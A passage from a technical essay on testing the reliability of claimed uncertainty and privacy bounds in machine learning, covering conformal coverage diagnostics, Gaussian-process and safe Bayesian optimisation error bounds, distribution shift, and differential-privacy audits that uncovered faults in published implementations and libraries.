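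### Predicting the misses

If misses are concentrated anywhere, a second model should be able to learn where. Braun and colleagues turned this idea into a test, which they call the excess risk of the target coverage:

1. Take labelled cases that played no part in fitting or calibration. Set Z = 1 for each hit and Z = 0 for each miss.
2. Divide the cases at random into five parts.
3. Train a classifier on four parts to estimate, from the input x alone, the probability h(x) that Z = 1.
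4. On the remaining part, compare the classifier's average loss with the loss from predicting 1 − α every time.
5. Repeat until each part has served once as the test part, and average the results.

If coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input, no classifier can do better than the constant on average. Any real improvement over the constant is therefore evidence of a violation.

The size of the improvement is also meaningful. Let p(x) be the true coverage at x. With squared loss, (Z − h(x))², the expected improvement works out as

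E[(1 − α − p(X))²] − E[(h(X) − p(X))²].

The first term is the average squared deviation of true coverage from the nominal level, which the tester wants to know. The second is the classifier's error, which is never negative. This error can therefore only reduce the expected improvement, so the test gives a lower bound on the deviation. In a slab search, by contrast, noise makes the failure look larger.

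Braun and colleagues recommend a version that estimates the average absolute deviation and only needs the classifier to predict whether coverage is above or below the nominal level. Suppose that level is 95%. When the classifier predicts coverage below 95%, a miss adds 0.95 points to the score and a hit subtracts 0.05. When it predicts coverage above 95%, the signs are reversed.

Suppose the classifier has learned that coverage is too low for cold hooks and too high for the rest. On the 10,000 hooks in the earlier table, it scores 120 × 0.95 − 80 × 0.05 = 110 points on the cold hooks and 9,420 × 0.05 − 380 × 0.95 = 110 points on the others. The average is 0.022 points per hook, so true coverage differs from 95% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A classifier that misjudged whether coverage was too low or too high for some hooks would score less.

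This measure averages over all hooks, so the small figure of 2.2 points hides the 55-point shortfall in the cold, much as marginal coverage does. The tester also needs to check where the estimates h(x) are low. The firm could give customers those estimates, so that the buyer of a cold hook would see the same interval labeled 40% instead of 95%.

To compare the test with older measures, Braun and colleagues simulated data with eight features, only one of which affects the spread of the outcome. They built two kinds of 90% interval. The first came from standard conformal prediction and had the same width everywhere, so its true coverage was off by 9.8 percentage points on average. The second used the true distribution and was right at every input. These are the results with 1,500 test cases:

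| Measure | Constant width | Correct everywhere | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% | 90% |
| Coverage gap over clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Worst-slab coverage, without splitting | 74.0% | 79.0% | 90% |
| Excess-risk test, average absolute deviation | 9.1 points | −0.5 points | 0 |

The cluster measures barely differed between the two, and the slab search reported a serious failure in both. Even with 50,000 test cases, the slab search reported a shortfall for the correct intervals. The excess-risk test came close to the right answer for both.

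The table can contain a negative value because the lower bound holds only for the expected improvement, not for every estimate of it. At 90% coverage, each bet has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so with 1,500 cases the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. A result of 1 percentage point would therefore be weak evidence, while a result of 9 is overwhelming.

A positive result also doesn't prove that coverage varies. If an unlucky calibration set has left coverage at 92% for every hook, a classifier that always predicts 92% will beat a constant prediction of 95%. The tester can distinguish uniformly low coverage from varying coverage by also comparing the classifier with a constant equal to the observed overall coverage.

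How much deviation a test detects depends a good deal on the classifier. On eight real datasets, Braun and colleagues compared the average deviation each classifier detected with the largest that any of them detected at any sample size. The best classifier reached 73% of that maximum, LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, reached 69%, and a classifier that simply used the clusters reached 34%.

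A result near zero shows only that this classifier found nothing with this much data. In the simulation, the pattern was fairly easy to learn because coverage changed smoothly with one feature and was wrong for most cases. If coverage fails only in a region that holds 0.1% of the inputs, 1,500 test cases will include one or two from that region, and no classifier can learn much from them.

Zhou and colleagues use almost the same classifier but summarise its results differently. Their index is the average distance between the classifier's estimates and the nominal level:

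index = (1/n) × Σ |h(xᵢ) − (1 − α)|.

This does not check whether the estimates predict misses better than the constant does. If true coverage is 90% everywhere but the estimates are off by 3 points in either direction, the index will be about 3 points even though there is no violation. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting the estimates to match observed frequencies. If the adjustment worked perfectly, the index couldn't overstate the deviation, because averaging true coverage over cases with the same estimate can't increase its average distance from the nominal level. On nine real datasets, the estimates typically differed from observed coverage by less than 1 percentage point.

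The index has two parts, one for coverage below the nominal level and one for coverage above it, so that a user can distinguish intervals that miss too often from intervals that are too wide. In an example with hourly bicycle rentals, standard conformal intervals had coverage close to 90% overall, but it fell below 60% during rush hours on warm days, and at night the intervals were wider than necessary. Intervals based on estimated quantiles largely removed the problem. The firm could use the same kind of map to decide which hooks to break next.

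Zhou and colleagues recommend at least 400 cases for training the classifier. That figure comes from simulations that aimed to rank several interval methods, so it is not a sample size for certifying that coverage is right. Even for ranking, agreement with the true order was only moderate with 500 cases (a correlation a little above 0.5). Their procedure also assesses intervals from a model fitted on half the data and then refits the model on all of it, so it tests the method more than the particular intervals that users will get.

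### Confident errors

Images have too many features for clusters or slabs to work well. Kaur and colleagues reduce each image to two numbers that should indicate where a classifier is likely to be wrong without any warning. One is the model's confidence in its top answer. The other is a trust score, which an earlier group of researchers proposed in 2018:

trust score = (distance to the nearest training example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class).

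The trust score calculation leaves out atypical training examples and measures distances between the images' features. If a model gives a 98% probability that a mole is harmless, but the image lies closer to known melanomas than to known harmless moles, the trust score is below 1. A low trust score despite high confidence suggests that the prediction is wrong.

A tester can sort cases into bins by these two numbers and measure coverage in each bin. This is valid because both numbers are known before the outcome. On ImageNet, with a nominal level of 90%, the average gap for standard conformal sets was 6.4 percentage points.

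Kaur and colleagues also use confidence and trust score to build better sets, with a threshold that varies with both instead of staying the same for every case. The effect on set size depended heavily on the data. On ImageNet, the gap fell to 4.4 points, but the average set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4, a size many users would find useless. On a collection of photographs of places with many rare classes, the gap fell from 5.6 points to 1.7 and the average set shrank from 43.5 labels to 37.1.

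They also report a much larger gap on ImageNet, 33 points, when they sort cases by confidence and by how highly the model ranked the true label. But that rank depends on the outcome. Any useful prediction set leaves out labels that the model ranks very low, so even an ideal method would have poor coverage in the bins where the true label ranks that low. The gap describes the misses well, but it doesn't measure how far the sets are from correct coverage at each input.

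The approach depends on the trust score tracking errors. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that where it doesn't, their sets may be no better than standard ones. Using the score for testing has the same limitation, since a model can be wrong about images that lie among training examples of the class it predicts.

### When labelled cases are unlimited

A lack of labelled cases limits all of these tests, but scientists who work with simulators can generate as many as they like. Astronomers, epidemiologists and others often have a simulator that produces data from parameters, such as an epidemic curve from an infection rate, and want to infer the parameters from observed data. In simulation-based inference, a neural network usually learns to do this from simulated examples. It outputs a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each parameter value given the data. A region that holds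 95% of this probability is a claim much like the firm's interval.

To test the claim, the scientist draws a parameter from the prior distribution (the assumed range of plausible values), simulates data using that parameter, computes the 95% region and checks whether the region contains the parameter. The expected coverage is the share of many repetitions in which it does. With 10,000 simulations, the standard error of this share is 0.2 percentage points at the 95% level. The scientist can repeat the check at any other level.

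Hermans and colleagues applied this test in 2021 to the main methods then in use, including neural networks and older methods that compare simulated data with real data. Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark, so its regions contained the true parameter less often than they should have. Averaging the results of several networks helped but did not provide a guarantee.

Expected coverage is still a marginal measure. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass the test, since a region with 95% of the prior probability contains 95% of the parameters drawn from the prior. But a scientist usually has one real observation and wants to know whether the region for that observation is right.

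Unlimited simulations don't solve this directly, because when the data have hundreds of dimensions, hardly any simulated dataset will resemble the real one closely enough to serve as a local test. In 2021, Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues proposed a local coverage test that fits a regression to many simulated cases to estimate how coverage depends on the data, much as the excess-risk test does. In 2023, Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues trained a classifier to distinguish true pairs of parameters and data from pairs in which the network had supplied the parameters. They then examined the classifier's output for the one real observation. The posterior is wrong at that observation if the classifier can tell the two kinds of pairs apart there.

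Both tests rely on a second model that has to learn well near the real observation, so a pass again means only that this model found no problem. A practical guide to simulation-based inference by Deistler and colleagues in 2025 treats validation with diagnostic tests as a regular stage of the work. Validation can still take a lot of computation, because some methods train a network for a single observation, and measuring their expected coverage requires training a new network for every simulated dataset. And since the simulator supplies all the correct answers, none of these tests can reveal that the simulator itself is wrong.

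## Error bounds in regions with little data

Every test in the previous section needs labelled cases from the region being tested. Where there are few or none, a model can still produce an error bound, but the bound depends mainly on an assumption about how that region resembles the regions with data.

Suppose the firm's model predicts that a certain hook will break at 50 kilonewtons at any temperature. The firm breaks copies of the hook at −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 °C, and every prediction is exactly right. The model's error at temperature T could still be

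error(T) = 30 × exp(−(T + 30)²/2) kilonewtons.

The formula gives a narrow peak that reaches 30 kilonewtons at −30 °C. At the five test temperatures it gives less than 10⁻²⁰ kilonewtons, so the results look the same as those of a perfect model.

A smoothness assumption can rule out the peak. If the breaking load changes by at most L kilonewtons per degree, it can differ from 50 by at most 10 × L midway between two tests 20 degrees apart. The same five measurements therefore give a bound of 2 kilonewtons if L is 0.2 and 10 kilonewtons if L is 1. Two measured loads may differ by more than L allows, which would show that L is too small, but the measurements can't show that L is large enough.

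### Gaussian processes

Engineers often make their smoothness assumption through a Gaussian process, a model that treats the unknown function as a random curve. Its kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), the correlation falls with distance at a rate that depends on the length scale ℓ. The model gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every input, with

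σ²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹c.

K contains the kernel values for all pairs of tested inputs, c contains those between x and each tested input, λ is the assumed noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't include the measured loads. Once the kernel is fixed, the stated uncertainty σ(x) depends on which inputs the firm tested, and a surprising load measurement doesn't change it.

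Between tests, σ depends heavily on the kernel. If two noise-free tests are 20 degrees apart and the standard deviation before any tests was 10 kilonewtons, σ at the midpoint is 1.7 kilonewtons with a length scale of 20 degrees. With a length scale of 5 degrees it is 9.8 kilonewtons, almost as high as if the firm had tested nothing.

In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, Karvonen and Oates (2026) give an example of severe failure, with all the data placed in one corner of a square domain, on a sixteenth of its area. With the Gaussian kernel, σ was practically zero even in a neighbouring part that contained no data. With two rougher Matérn kernels, σ rose quickly outside the corner, as most users would expect. Using the Gaussian kernel means assuming that the function is so smooth that its values near any one point determine it everywhere, which is rarely true of quantities engineers measure.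 Estimating the length scale from the data does not solve the problem.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a kernel. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports a test of nominal 95% intervals on a simple simulated system. The intervals covered about 34% of test points with Gaussian kernels and 74.5% with a Matérn kernel, although the Gaussian kernels predicted more accurately.

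### The unknown norm in safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to tune a machine or a treatment with few trials. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the algorithm must also avoid any setting whose performance falls below a threshold h, because a single bad trial might crash a robot or hurt a patient. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), starts from a setting known to be safe. After each trial, it computes a lower limit on performance and adds settings to its safe set if that limit and an assumed maximum slope imply that their performance is above h. It then tries an uncertain setting from the set.

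Its safety depends on a bound that holds at all inputs and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β × σ(x).

One valid choice of the multiplier is

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ),

where R limits the size of the noise and B is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function f. The algorithm can calculate everything else from the data and the chosen settings, but the user has to supply R and B.

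The norm measures how large and how uneven a function is, relative to the kernel. A bump with the kernel's shape and a height of 10 has a norm of 10. A narrower bump of the same height has a larger norm, and for the Gaussian kernel the norm is infinite if the bump is less than about 0.7 times as wide as the kernel. A limit on the norm therefore excludes tall, narrow peaks, much as a limit on the slope does.

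B limits the norm of the unknown function. Without noise, the error at x is at most σ(x) × √(B² − ‖μ‖²), where ‖μ‖ is the norm of the model's prediction. Any function that fits the measurements has a norm of at least ‖μ‖, and a larger B lets it differ more from the prediction between measurements. If ‖μ‖ is 6 and x is so far from the data that σ(x) is 1, the error can be up to 8 with B = 10 and up to about 19 with B = 20.

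Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) say in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that nobody knows how to get B from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how fast a machine's performance changes with a setting, but not the norm of the performance function in a space of functions defined by a kernel. As far as they could establish, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the valid β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2 and sometimes 3 or 4. Two standard deviations give roughly a 95% interval at one input for functions drawn at random from the model, but SafeOpt needs a bound that holds at every input for one fixed function. For a function with a norm of 10, the formula gives a β of more than 10.

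To see how often β = 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, all between 0 and 1, which left three quarters of the interval without data. They fitted a Gaussian process to each dataset with the correct kernel and length scale, and counted a failure if the function left the band μ ± 2σ at any point. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 runs failed. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function. This is a demanding test, but SafeOpt relies on the function staying inside the band at every point.

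A failed bound doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10, and varied what it assumed:

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) | Slope limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
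| Runs that never started exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance, share of the possible gain | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

The permitted failure probability δ was 1%. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate was within that limit, but the guarantee applies to each function separately, and 13.4% of runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial. Users can't just choose a very large B for safety, because when B was twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs never got started. Knowing B isn't enough either, because the norm depends on the kernel. Unsafe trials reappeared when the length scale was set four times too long.

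The last column of the table is their remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It still uses the Gaussian process to choose promising settings, but it decides which ones are safe from just two numbers, a limit L on the slope and a limit E on the noise. After a measurement y at one setting, any setting at distance d is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h.

If a trial scores 60, the noise is at most 1, the threshold is 50 and the score changes by at most 2 per degree, then every setting within 4.5 degrees is safe. This hard bound does not depend on the choice of β or kernel.

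That column has no unsafe trials, which follows from the proof. The experiment used a slope limit 10% above the steepest slope found on a fine grid, so it did not test whether an engineer could find such a limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, suggests deriving the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations and leaves practitioners to judge each case. An engineer can at least debate a slope in kilonewtons per degree on physical grounds, though a limit based on behavior at room temperature would be wrong for steel that turns brittle in the cold.

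### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm and tries to estimate it, objecting that the slope and the noise limit are usually unknown too. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms, and sets B at least as high as the average norm plus a margin for chance. The guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function.

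*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a tighter method, which takes a value near the top of the list of random norms as its estimate. It assumes that the real function's norm is one more draw from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the paper's settings give 99% confidence that the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 test functions, well within the 10% allowed. However, the test functions, like the random ones, were sums of kernel-shaped bumps at random positions, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of function, such as a flat one with a single sharp drop. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial, but even 30 independent successes would not rule out a failure rate of almost 10%.

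Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they have replaced a guess about the norm with an assumption about which functions are likely to occur. They also point out why data from safe settings may mislead. A system whose deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at each step settles down, while one whose deviation grows by a factor of 1.0001 eventually diverges. Performance can therefore change abruptly at the edge of the safe region, which the algorithm is meant never to cross. They estimate norms only locally, around the trials already made, so that rough behaviour far away doesn't affect the estimates, but the assumption must still hold nearby.

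*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from both groups, estimates the norm from measurements. Finite data alone give only a lower bound, because the noise-free Gaussian process prediction is the function with the smallest norm that fits the measurements. The method computes this smallest norm for denser and denser grids of measurements, fits a curve to its growth and extrapolates to an infinitely fine grid. The theory behind the curve assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The user must also be able to take noise-free measurements safely at any point, so the method suits a function that a computer can evaluate, but not a robot that might crash. If a narrow peak falls between the points of even the finest grid measured, the computed norms will level off as though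 the peak weren't there.

Theorists still commonly assume a known limit on the norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), for example, improves other parts of the bound but makes this assumption.

### When the mix of cases changes

Conformal prediction needs no smoothness, but it does need new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, relaxes this requirement. It allows the mix of inputs to change, provided that the relation between input and outcome stays the same and the change in the mix is known:

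1. Give each calibration case a weight w(x), the frequency of such inputs in the new setting divided by their frequency in the calibration data.
2. Add up these weights, together with the weight of the new case.
3. Set the margin q at the smallest score for which the calibration cases with scores up to q hold 95% of the total weight.

In the earlier example, the share of cold hooks rose from 2% to 20% and overall coverage fell to about 85%. Weighting corrects this by giving each cold hook a weight of 10 and every other hook about 0.8. With the bell curves from that example, the margin grows from 4 to about 8.7 kilonewtons and overall coverage returns to 95%. Coverage is still only 75% for the cold hooks and almost 100% for the others, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage over the new mix.

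Weights also reduce the amount of information in the calibration data. Its effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

If ten of 1,000 calibration points have weight 50 and the rest have weight 1, the weights sum to 1,490 and their squares sum to 25,990, so the effective sample size is about 85. The ten heavy points hold a third of the weight, so the margin depends heavily on whether their errors happen to be large or small. A new case with a weight of 80 would hold more than 5% of the total. The calibration points would then hold less than the required 95%, and the method would return an infinite interval, which gives no usable bound.

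This happens often in practice. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested the method on seven engineering datasets. Under a moderate shift, it gave no finite interval for 54% of cases in a dataset of buildings, where the effective sample size was 12, and for 76% in a dataset of yachts, where it was 7. In the four datasets with an effective sample size above 120, it gave no finite interval for at most 1% of cases. The team had created most of these shifts, so it knew the exact weights for six datasets. The method gave no finite interval for 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with estimated ones, so the small samples caused the problem, rather than errors in the weights.

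Reweighting can't help if the relation between input and outcome changes. One of the datasets comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Lawal and colleagues calibrated several models on data from before December and used them through the winter, when cold weather and ageing altered the sensor's response. Coverage was 93–97% on a random held-out sample of hours from the earlier months, so testing on that sample did not reveal the later drop. From December to March, coverage was 69–74% for a Gaussian process and 86–93% for a conformal method without weights.

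Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, studied three families of models that classify images by matching them to text. They calibrated prediction sets on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested them on sketches of the same objects. Overall coverage fell from the nominal 90% to about 86%, but coverage for the worst class was practically zero. Between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, a class with true coverage of 90% would hardly ever fall that low by chance.

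Performance on photographs was a poor guide to which classes would have low coverage on sketches. A class's coverage on sketches had a correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but only 0.06 to 0.19 with the measures of performance on photographs that Sharma and Dutta tried. Separate thresholds for each class, learned from photographs, left the worst class at zero coverage. A method that uses unlabelled sketches brought overall coverage back to about 90% but also left the worst class at zero. For one model, raising the nominal level to 99.9% lifted the worst class only to 31%, with prediction sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 classes on average.

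Another method for using photographs and unlabelled sketches might do somewhat better on this shift, but it can't provide a general guarantee. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the shift may take any form, no rule can find the right threshold for every class without labels from the new setting.

### Testing a region directly

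A tester with no data from the region of interest can simulate this by leaving out a region that does have data. The firm could hold out all its results from below −20 °C, fit and calibrate the model on the rest, and check the intervals on the held-out hooks. Unlike a random split, this measures how the model performs in conditions unlike those in its training data.

Lawal and colleagues left a region out of the training data in five of their datasets, then tested predictions there. For example, they trained on concrete up to 28 days old and predicted the strength of older concrete, and they trained on a power plant's cooler hours and predicted its output in the hottest quarter. On ordinary held-out cases, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% in every dataset. In the left-out regions, coverage averaged 46% across the 11 methods that always give an interval, and individual results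 ranged from 0% to 100%.

The buildings dataset shows one cause. The models were trained to predict heating needs on buildings with glazing of up to 25%, then tested on buildings with 40%. Models based on decision trees can't continue a trend beyond their training data, so they repeated their prediction for 25% glazing, about 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, when the true average was 25.4. Their intervals contained the true value for 2–4% of the buildings. Conformal calibration didn't help because it set the width of its margin using data on which the predictions were good.

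Gaussian processes did better on average, but their coverage depended on the kernel. In a dataset on ship engines, the Gaussian kernel covered every left-out case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes and therefore useless. A rougher kernel, chosen because it did better on validation data, covered 80%. For the buildings, the same kind of switch raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the methods the team tuned, improvement on validation data correlated at 0.33 with improvement on ordinary test cases and at 0.04 with improvement under the most severe shifts.

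A poor result in a left-out region is good evidence against a claim that a method's intervals are reliable beyond its data. A good result is weaker evidence for the claim, because the method may still fail farther from the data. For example, a method that passes a test on hooks at −40 °C using data from above −20 °C may fail at lower temperatures, where the steel may turn brittle. The tester also has to leave out whole units. In a dataset of jet engines, Lawal and colleagues compared calibration on complete engines with calibration on random readings, some from engines the model had trained on. Using random readings lowered coverage on new engines by 2–6 percentage points, and by up to 12 points in the worst stage of engine life, because the model's errors were smaller on engines it had trained on.

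New measurements in the region are better evidence, but they can take a lot of work. In Sharma and Dutta's study, fifteen labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in all, raised coverage for the worst class only to about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the calibration rule could guarantee coverage only by including every class in the prediction set. Full recalibration with labelled sketches raised the worst class to 75%. Much of the remaining gap to 90% may be due to chance, since the worst of 1,000 classes with 50 test images each would score about 74% even if true coverage were 90% in every class.

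Measurements can also be dangerous, which is why safe Bayesian optimisation exists. A Gaussian process with too smooth a kernel has a tiny σ even in places where it has no data, so a tester who measures where σ is largest would never check those places. Choosing points from a grid, at random from the region or on an engineer's suspicion doesn't depend on the kernel in this way.

A more accurate simulator can replace measurements that would be too expensive or dangerous. It can produce thousands of results in a region where the firm could afford ten tests, enough to find a fairly narrow peak in the model's error. But the simulator can be wrong too, and engineers have usually checked it against the same scarce measurements. Breaking even a few hooks at −30 °C would test both the model and the simulator.

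## Audits by attack: privacy, adversarial robustness and prediction sets

A tester might break hooks at −30 °C because they suspect the model fails there. They can also work like an attacker and build the case on which a claimed limit is most likely to fail. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. The 2020 US census and Google's next-word prediction models both use it (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*).

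### The meaning of epsilon

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and publishes it. The training includes random noise, so it produces a slightly different model each time. An outsider who has the model wants to know whether the data included the record of one patient, Anna. The training is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for any set S of possible models,

P(model in S, trained with Anna's record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, trained without it) + δ.

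The same must hold with the two datasets swapped, and for every possible dataset and every possible record.

ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become because one person is in the data. If ε is 0, that person's record makes no difference. If ε is 0.21, the record can make a result at most 1.23 times as likely, and if ε is 2.79, at most about 16 times as likely. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for exceptions, often 1 in 100,000.

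The standard way to train a model privately is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step, it caps each example's contribution at a fixed size, sums the contributions, and adds random noise proportional to that cap. A proof then derives ε from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

A claimed ε puts a hard bound on a ratio of probabilities, so a single record whose ratio exceeds the bound refutes the claim. But measuring that ratio requires training the model repeatedly.

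### From guesses to a lower limit

The audit turns the definition around:

1. Train many models with a chosen record and many without it.
2. Let an attacker guess, for each model, whether the record was in the data. A simple rule is to guess "in" if the model's loss (its error in training) on that record is below a threshold, since models usually fit their own training examples better.
3. Call the share of "in" guesses the true-positive rate (TPR) for models trained with the record, and the false-positive rate (FPR) for models trained without it.
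4. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker guesses "in". The definition then becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the right-hand side is larger than the claimed ε, the claim is false. But both rates are estimates, so an attacker who makes one lucky "in" guess in 1,000 models and no false ones would get an infinite lower limit for ε. Auditors therefore use a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR.

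*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) applied this to Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers claimed ε = 0.21 with δ = 10⁻⁵ for a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner.

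| Training data | Models | "In" guesses | Confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra digit | 100,000 | 4,922 | at least 4,491 |
| Without it | 100,000 | 174 | at most 274 |

The lower limit is ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274), which is just over 2.79, or 13 times the claimed value. The chance that sampling error explains the result is less than one in ten billion. The attacker failed to recognise 95% of the models trained with the extra digit, but the ratio of the two rates was still far too high for the claimed value to be correct.

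Tramèr and colleagues used about 28,000 other models to choose the digit and the threshold, then discarded them to avoid the winner's curse. A smaller audit of a thousand models, taking about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

The fault was in the code, which averaged the loss over batches of 4,096 examples and so already divided each example's contribution by 4,096. It applied the size limit after this division, but then divided the limit by 4,096 again when it calculated the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise. The attack could only demonstrate an ε of 2.79, but with so little noise the true value may have been far higher.

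### When the attack fails

A weaker attack would not have exposed the false claim. If the attacker had guessed "in" for 6% of the models trained with the digit and 5% of the others, the lower limit would have been 0.18, which is compatible with the claimed 0.21. An attack can be weak because the auditor picked an unsuitable record, used a poor rule for guessing or saw too little of the training.

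An audit can also be weak because it uses too few models. With 1,000 models in each group, even an attacker who never guesses wrong can show with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 5.6, because the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 in this way takes at least 11,000 models in each group.

An audit's confidence level limits the risk of rejecting a true guarantee, but not how often the attack would miss a false one. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if an audit fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured, at some level of confidence, that it holds. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers every possible record, so an attack's failure on one record does not confirm it.

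If the lower limit is above the claimed ε, the audit refutes the claim at the chosen confidence level. If it is below, the true ε could be anywhere above the limit, and how informative the limit is depends on the attack.

### Stronger attacks with fewer training runs

The first audits of this kind, from 2013 on, often ran a program millions of times, which is infeasible for a model that takes days to train. Auditors have since reduced the number of runs by assuming more about the program or by testing many records at once.

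Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use the fact that the noise in DP-SGD follows a bell curve. The attacker then has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, and

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Take an attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%, and ignore sampling error. The general formula gives a lower limit of 1.1 for ε. The bell curves must be about one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 if δ is 10⁻⁵. The auditor has inferred rare results from common ones, in the way that someone who knows the average and spread of people's heights can estimate the number of giants without meeting any.

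This method needs only two training runs if the auditor can see every update during training. The measured ε came close to the proved value on ordinary datasets, and the audits found coding faults that earlier methods had missed. Other researchers had found less leakage on some datasets than on others and suggested that the data explained the difference. Nasr and colleagues attribute most of it to weak attacks. Their own method also has a weakness, because it assumes the noise has a particular shape, which a faulty program might not produce.

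Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, need only a single run. They prepare many test records, known as canaries, and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each flip and may skip the doubtful ones. If δ is negligible, the chance of guessing a flip correctly is at most

e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

For ε = 0.21, the limit on guessing accuracy is 55%, so 600 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute the claim. All the canaries went into the same model, so the difficult part was proving that the guesses can be treated much like results from separate runs.

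On an image classifier with a proved ε of 4, the method gave a lower limit of 1.8. This is consistent with the proof, but the audit would not have detected the error if the developers had wrongly claimed an ε of 2.

Annamalai and colleagues set three goals for an audit: it should need few runs, test the whole program without altering it, and give a lower bound on ε that is close to the true value. They report that recent audits meet the first and third goals for simple algorithms but are still far from meeting both for complex ones such as DP-SGD. Some audits need few runs and give a close bound, but only by altering the program heavily, so they can miss many kinds of fault.

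### Faults in privacy libraries

An auditor with access to the source code can check a program's internal steps as well as its output. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on a second dataset that differs by one record, and substitute the recorded outputs for the new ones. Everything that should be independent of private data must then be identical in both runs. If the program takes a different path in the second run, private data have leaked. They also check whether the inputs to each noise step differ between runs by more than the program allowed for when it set the amount of noise.

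They tested 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations, including these:

- SmartNoise made a copy of the data with extreme values removed, but then calculated the covariances from the original data. A single extreme record could have an unlimited effect on the result.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression set some of its noise from the lower limit of a variable and ignored the upper limit. For a variable that runs from 0 to 100, the noise could be zero.
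- Synthcity added no noise at all under one possible setting.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could apply two private steps to the same column and count only one, so that the true cost was 2ε when it reported ε.
- Opacus used the exact number of training records in its calculations, although that number was itself private under the definition the library followed. This matters mainly for small datasets.

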